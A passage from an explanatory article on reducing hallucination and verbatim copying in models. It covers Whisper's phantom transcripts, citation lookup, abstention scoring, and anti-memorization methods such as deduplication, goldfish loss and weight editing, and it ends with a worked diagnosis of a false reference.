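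Fine-tuning a model on the correct facts carries a different risk. If those facts are new to the model, training on them can increase its errors about facts it already knew. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) interprets this increase as forgetting. After fine-tuning, a developer should test unrelated facts as well as the corrected ones.

### Teaching Whisper when a phrase is wrong

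Deleting misplaced text is often a poor remedy because the text is correct in other contexts. People do say "thank you for watching", and a speech recognizer must transcribe it when they do. The model has to learn when the phrase is wrong. The most fully documented attempt to teach this is Husein Zolkepli's *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026).

One remedy is to add recordings without speech to the training data, each paired with an empty transcript, but this can also make the model less likely to transcribe real speech. The developer Mesolitica used this method when it fine-tuned a version of Whisper for Malay. The resulting model produced words for 16.7 percent of silent clips, compared with 59.5 percent for the OpenAI model it started from. But it produced nothing for 58 percent of recordings of repeated speech, and it recovered only 41.1 percent of a set of spoken phrases, down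 from 68 percent.

Zolkepli's remedy was to add spoken recordings of the phrases that Whisper tends to invent. Zolkepli merged existing lists, including some that other developers use to delete bad transcripts, and used speech software to turn the recurring phrases into 22,845 training clips. The training data then paired music and noise with an empty transcript, and a spoken "thank you for watching" with those words.

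To test the idea, Zolkepli fine-tuned Whisper large-v3 in 33 pairs of runs. The two runs in a pair had the same settings, but only one included the spoken phrases. Including them reduced the words produced over real recordings without speech in 31 pairs and improved the recovery of spoken phrases in 32. The model that Zolkepli considers the best compares with the original as follows:

| Model | Words over silence | Words over real recordings without speech | Spoken phrases recovered |
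|---|---|---|---|
| Original large-v3 | 61.9% | 99.9% | 69.8% |
| Repaired large-v3 | 2.4% | 47.8% | 82.7% |

The best model comes from one of the two pairs in which leaving out the spoken phrases reduced invented words. The other model in that pair, without the phrases, produced words over only 15 percent of the real recordings without speech, but it missed almost half of the spoken phrases. It would have ranked above the best model if the test had counted only invented words.

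The improvement on silent clips is less precise than it looks because there were only 42 of them, so 2.4 percent is a single clip. The 47.8 percent figure, from 4,421 real recordings, better shows what remains unsolved. Speech software also produced the test phrases, so the model may have partly adapted to artificial voices. The model's average character error rate across 58 languages rose from 0.305 to 0.398.

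Adding the phrases reduced the share of empty transcripts in the training data from 77 to 47 percent. Zolkepli regards this as part of how the remedy works, but the same amount of ordinary speech might have had a similar effect. A third set of runs with other sentences in place of the phrases would settle the question.

Abbasihafshejani and Jadliwala found a remedy that requires no retraining. They compared Whisper's internal activity on non-speech clips that triggered false text with its activity on clips that didn't, then subtracted the main difference while the model was running. When they applied this only to clips that Whisper scored as possibly silent, the average rate of false transcripts fell from 31.3 to 3.7 percent. This remedy also lost some speech, between 0.4 and 10 percent of genuine clips depending on the model and test set.

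### Why filtering a teacher's errors isn't enough

Developers often train a smaller or more specialized "student" model on the transcripts of a "teacher" such as Whisper. They usually filter out the teacher's hallucinated transcripts first. Filtering cleans the data, but Zolkepli argues that the student still ends up with the teacher's weakness.

Suppose the teacher transcribes a clip of music as "thank you for watching". The filter deletes both the clip and its false transcript, so the student never learns that music should produce an empty transcript. It learns only to turn speech into fluent text, and later it produces fluent text for music too. A correction would have kept the clip and replaced the false transcript with an empty one.

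The problem is even harder to see in many speech collections because their makers have already removed the parts of the recordings without speech. Zolkepli's search for Whisper failures kept 0.41 percent of clips in one such collection of podcasts and YouTube audio, compared with 54.7 percent in a collection of uncut YouTube audio. These figures support the explanation, but Zolkepli didn't compare student models trained with and without the filter, so the inherited weakness remains a well-reasoned inference.

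The same reasoning probably applies to references. If a developer deletes every training example where a teacher model invented a paper, the student model gets no examples where the right answer is that no such paper is known.

### Looking up the record

When a model combines details from several real papers into one reference, each detail is already correct in its training data, so correcting the data helps little. The model can instead copy the details from a record of the right paper. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three models with web search the titles and first authors of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference to each. The models got 83.6 percent of the details right, but only 50.9 percent of the references were correct in every detail.

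The researchers then retrieved a database record for each paper and had the model compare it with the first answer, field by field. The share of fully correct references rose to 78.3 percent, and the revision introduced errors into only 0.8 percent of the details that had been right. When GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 instead had to search, look up the record and write the reference in one process, that figure was 4.8 percent.

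The 78.3 percent figure is probably optimistic, because the lookups started from the paper's known web address, DOI or title, and much of the answer key came from the same lookup tool. In the one-process version, which is closer to ordinary use, the models had to find the identifier themselves, and about 70 percent of their references were fully correct.

Lookup works best when a reference identifies the right paper but gets a few details wrong. It fully corrected 57.9 percent of the references with only one or two errors, but only two of the 14 that described a different paper. A checker should confirm the author, title and year before it corrects the page numbers, or it may produce an accurate reference to the wrong work. The link-checking tool urlhealth has a similar limit because it tests only whether a link works.

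### Declining to answer

If a fact never appeared in the training data, correcting that data won't help. The singleton bound predicts errors on such facts even when the corpus contains no mistakes. A search may supply the answer, but if it finds nothing, the model should say that it doesn't know.

How developers score answers affects whether a model guesses. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns zero, guessing is always worthwhile. If a wrong answer instead loses three points, a guess with probability p of being right earns p − 3(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 75 percent. This rule works only if the model's confidence reflects how likely it is to be right, which Guo and Li's theorem gives reason to doubt. For references, searching a database is a safer test than relying on the model's confidence.

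HALLMARK measures abstention, though in a rule-based reference checker rather than a chatbot. The checker left 14 percent of references undecided and caught 99.2 percent of the false ones among the rest. That figure fell to 82 percent when Kim and colleagues counted every undecided reference as genuine, so abstention helps only if somebody follows up on the undecided cases.

In the Whisper results, models that saw too few examples of real speech began to ignore it and return empty transcripts, which are a form of abstention. Developers who train a chatbot to say "I don't know" probably also need to include similar questions that it can answer, so that it learns to tell the two kinds apart.

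### What anti-copying measures cost

Developers also have reasons to reduce copying of accurate text, such as copyright and privacy. Some of their methods weaken factual recall or produce misquotations, while others seem to have only minor drawbacks.

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text from the corpus, belongs mostly to the second group. *Merlin* reports that a 2022 study reduced verbatim memorization about tenfold this way. *Scalable Frequency- and Length-Aware Subdocument Deduplication for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026) measured how deduplication affects model ability. Removing duplicate documents lowered the average score on eight tests slightly, from 51.89 to 51.51. Removing repeated passages within documents raised it to about 52.9, with gains on TriviaQA, a test of factual recall.

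The number of copies of a document can still be useful information. *FineWeb2* (2025) found that deduplication generally helped, though by different amounts in different languages. Repeating some documents during training, based on how many copies each originally had, improved results further. This reintroduces repetition, so it may also restore some copying of training text.

Goldfish loss changes the training objective rather than the corpus. The training software skips a fraction of the tokens when it calculates the loss, so the model never learns to predict them. When the model later starts to reproduce a passage, it has to guess the skipped tokens and soon departs from the original. The software chooses which tokens to skip based on the tokens before them, so it skips the same ones in identical copies of a passage.

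*Positional Fragility in LLMs* (2025) tested token skipping with passages that models saw up to 128 times. An 8-billion-parameter model trained without skipping reproduced most of them with a similarity score above 0.95 out of 1. With 2 percent of tokens skipped, scores stayed below 0.4, and results on general tests were as good or better. *Apertus* (2025) used the method for the full pretraining of models with up to 70 billion parameters, and copying stayed at the baseline no matter how often a passage appeared. In *Democratizing AI* (2025), skipping half of the tokens reduced a 405-billion-parameter model's exact copying to about the level of control text.

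*A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) reports that models copied less but also predicted text less well when they skipped a quarter or a third of tokens. Even lighter skipping could affect facts that always appear in the same words. A model should still learn a birthday that many pages express differently, because different words are skipped on each page, but it could miss a page number in a reference that everyone copies identically, because the number could be skipped every time. General test scores would hardly show such losses.

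Editing a finished model costs more factual recall. Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, split the weight matrices of OLMo-2 7B into components and estimated how much each one mattered across a sample of training text. Components that many texts share matter a lot on average. Those that serve only a few memorized passages matter little, so the researchers removed them from three layers. The effects varied greatly by task:

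| Task | Performance after the edit |
|---|---|
| Exact recitation of memorized training passages | Fell from 99.9% to 3.4% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% of the original score |
| Facts from memory | 74–86% of the original score |
| Facts from a supplied document | 93–99% of the original score |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% of the original score |

Accuracy changed little on common facts, such as a country's largest city, but fell by up to 78 percent on rarer ones, such as the names of companies' chief executives. A developer who removes copying this way may therefore get more invented answers about obscure subjects. Since the model could still read facts from a document almost as well as before, retrieval could make up for much of the loss.

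### From quotations to misquotations

Merullo and colleagues also tested famous historical quotations, and here editing the model did turn some accurate quotations into altered ones. Before any edit, the model completed almost every quotation exactly. After their edit, it completed 16.1 percent exactly and another 7.7 percent with up to a quarter of the tokens wrong. An older method, which switches off individual weights, left 60 percent exact and 19 percent slightly wrong. A slightly wrong quotation is arguably worse than none, because readers will take it for the real one.

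Chen and colleagues found a larger loss when they trained models to paraphrase. They collected 16,000 passages that a model had memorized and had another model reword them. Training then minimized this loss:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(π(y)/π₀(y)) − log(π(x)/π₀(x))])

Here x is the memorized passage and y is its paraphrase. The model being trained gives them probabilities π(x) and π(y), and the original model gives them π₀(x) and π₀(y). The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets the strength of the effect. The loss falls when the paraphrase becomes more probable and the memorized passage becomes less probable.

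In Llama 3.1 8B, this training cut copying from books from 15.6 to 1.6 percent, although the training passages came from web pages. But the share of well-known texts that the model could quote also fell, from 26.5 to 1.5 percent. A quotation counted if it contained at least half of the original words in order, so most of the requested quotations no longer resembled their sources. If a model presents such a paraphrase as Dickens's own words, the training meant to reduce copying has caused a hallucination.

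The researchers largely solved this by training an instruction-following model, Tulu 3 8B, with two labels, "Copying: Yes" and "Copying: No", and reversing the preference when the label was "Copying: Yes". With copying allowed, the model quoted 27.5 percent of the texts, compared with 28 percent before. With copying forbidden, its copying from web pages fell from 19.9 to 7.6 percent, though it followed instructions less well. The memorized text evidently stayed in the weights, so this method may do little for a developer whose legal problem is the model itself.

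*CopyShield* (2026) compared several defences and found that preference training had another side effect, which was that the model got stuck in repetitive paraphrasing in 55 percent of answers to questions that didn't ask for exact text. A method that adjusts the probabilities during generation gave the most coherent answers. It reduced the share of answers that annotators considered a copyright risk from 48 to 28 percent, but made answers to questions slightly less useful.

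When a user asks for a quotation, a filter that replaces a word whenever the output matches too long a stretch of protected text will misquote the source by design. Ending the output or linking to the source avoids both the copying and the misquotation.

### Does better recall lead to more copying?

More repetition usually improves both, as in the Hubble experiments. *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models* concludes from experiments with artificial languages that a model must memorize some of its training text to learn a language as well as it can. But different measures of memorization gave conflicting results. As learning improved, models could reproduce more strings, while having seen a particular string could help them less.

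Improving factual recall doesn't always require more repetition, however. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found that the conditions that favour verbatim memorization may differ from those that favour learning facts. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) improved recall without showing the target facts more often. Its models were first trained to answer questions about other countries, either about their currencies or with deliberately wrong capitals. They were then trained on plain statements of new capitals. Both kinds of question training made the models much better at answering questions about the new capitals, so they had learned how to respond to a type of question as well as the facts. Such training is a promising way to improve recall without encouraging recitation.

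Further training on familiar text is riskier. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) fine-tuned models on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are in the public domain, and the models then reproduced much more of Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*. Fine-tuning on artificial stories had little effect. Woolf's novels were probably in the pretraining data, and training on them again probably revived the models' recall of other books. A developer who tries to improve factual recall by repeating pretraining text should test again for copying afterwards.

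### Diagnosing one suspicious output

The false reference that Niimi obtained from GPT-4.1 is a good test of the whole procedure. It credits Ian Goodfellow and colleagues with "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives", in *Communications of the ACM*, 2023.

1. **Check that it is really false.** Search several databases and the journal's own contents. Niimi matched the reference to a 2020 article by the same group in the same journal, with a different title. The reference is therefore wrong as written, and this isn't a false alarm.

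2. **Search the training corpus, or a substitute.** OpenAI keeps GPT-4.1's corpus secret, so the best available option is to search for the full false title in public web collections and on pages from before June 2024, when the training data ended. An early page with the same title would suggest a copied error, while finding none would leave the question open.

3. **Search for the parts.** The two halves of the title and the journal match three real articles by Goodfellow or close co-authors, and the year matches the sample entry in Niimi's prompt. Every part has a plausible source, which points to recombination.

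4. **Sample again.** Repeat the request a few dozen times, and change the year in the sample entry. If the year in the answer changes too, it came from the prompt. If the subtitle varies while the authors stay the same, the model is probably assembling the reference anew each time. An identical answer every time would fit either a copied error or a strong false association.

5. **Compare models.** Put the same request to models from other companies, including one with a public corpus. If several give the same false title, a common source is more likely, and it is worth searching the web again. If only GPT-4.1 gives it, recombination becomes more likely.

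6. **Choose the remedy.** A user should look up the 2020 article and replace every detail from its record. Abstention would be the wrong choice here, because a real paper on the subject exists.

The diagnosis stays uncertain at the second step, since a page with the complete false reference could be in OpenAI's data. The lookup corrects the reference for the user either way, but OpenAI's remedy depends on the cause. If such a page exists, deleting it might solve the problem, but if the model combined the details itself, they came from real papers that should stay in the corpus.
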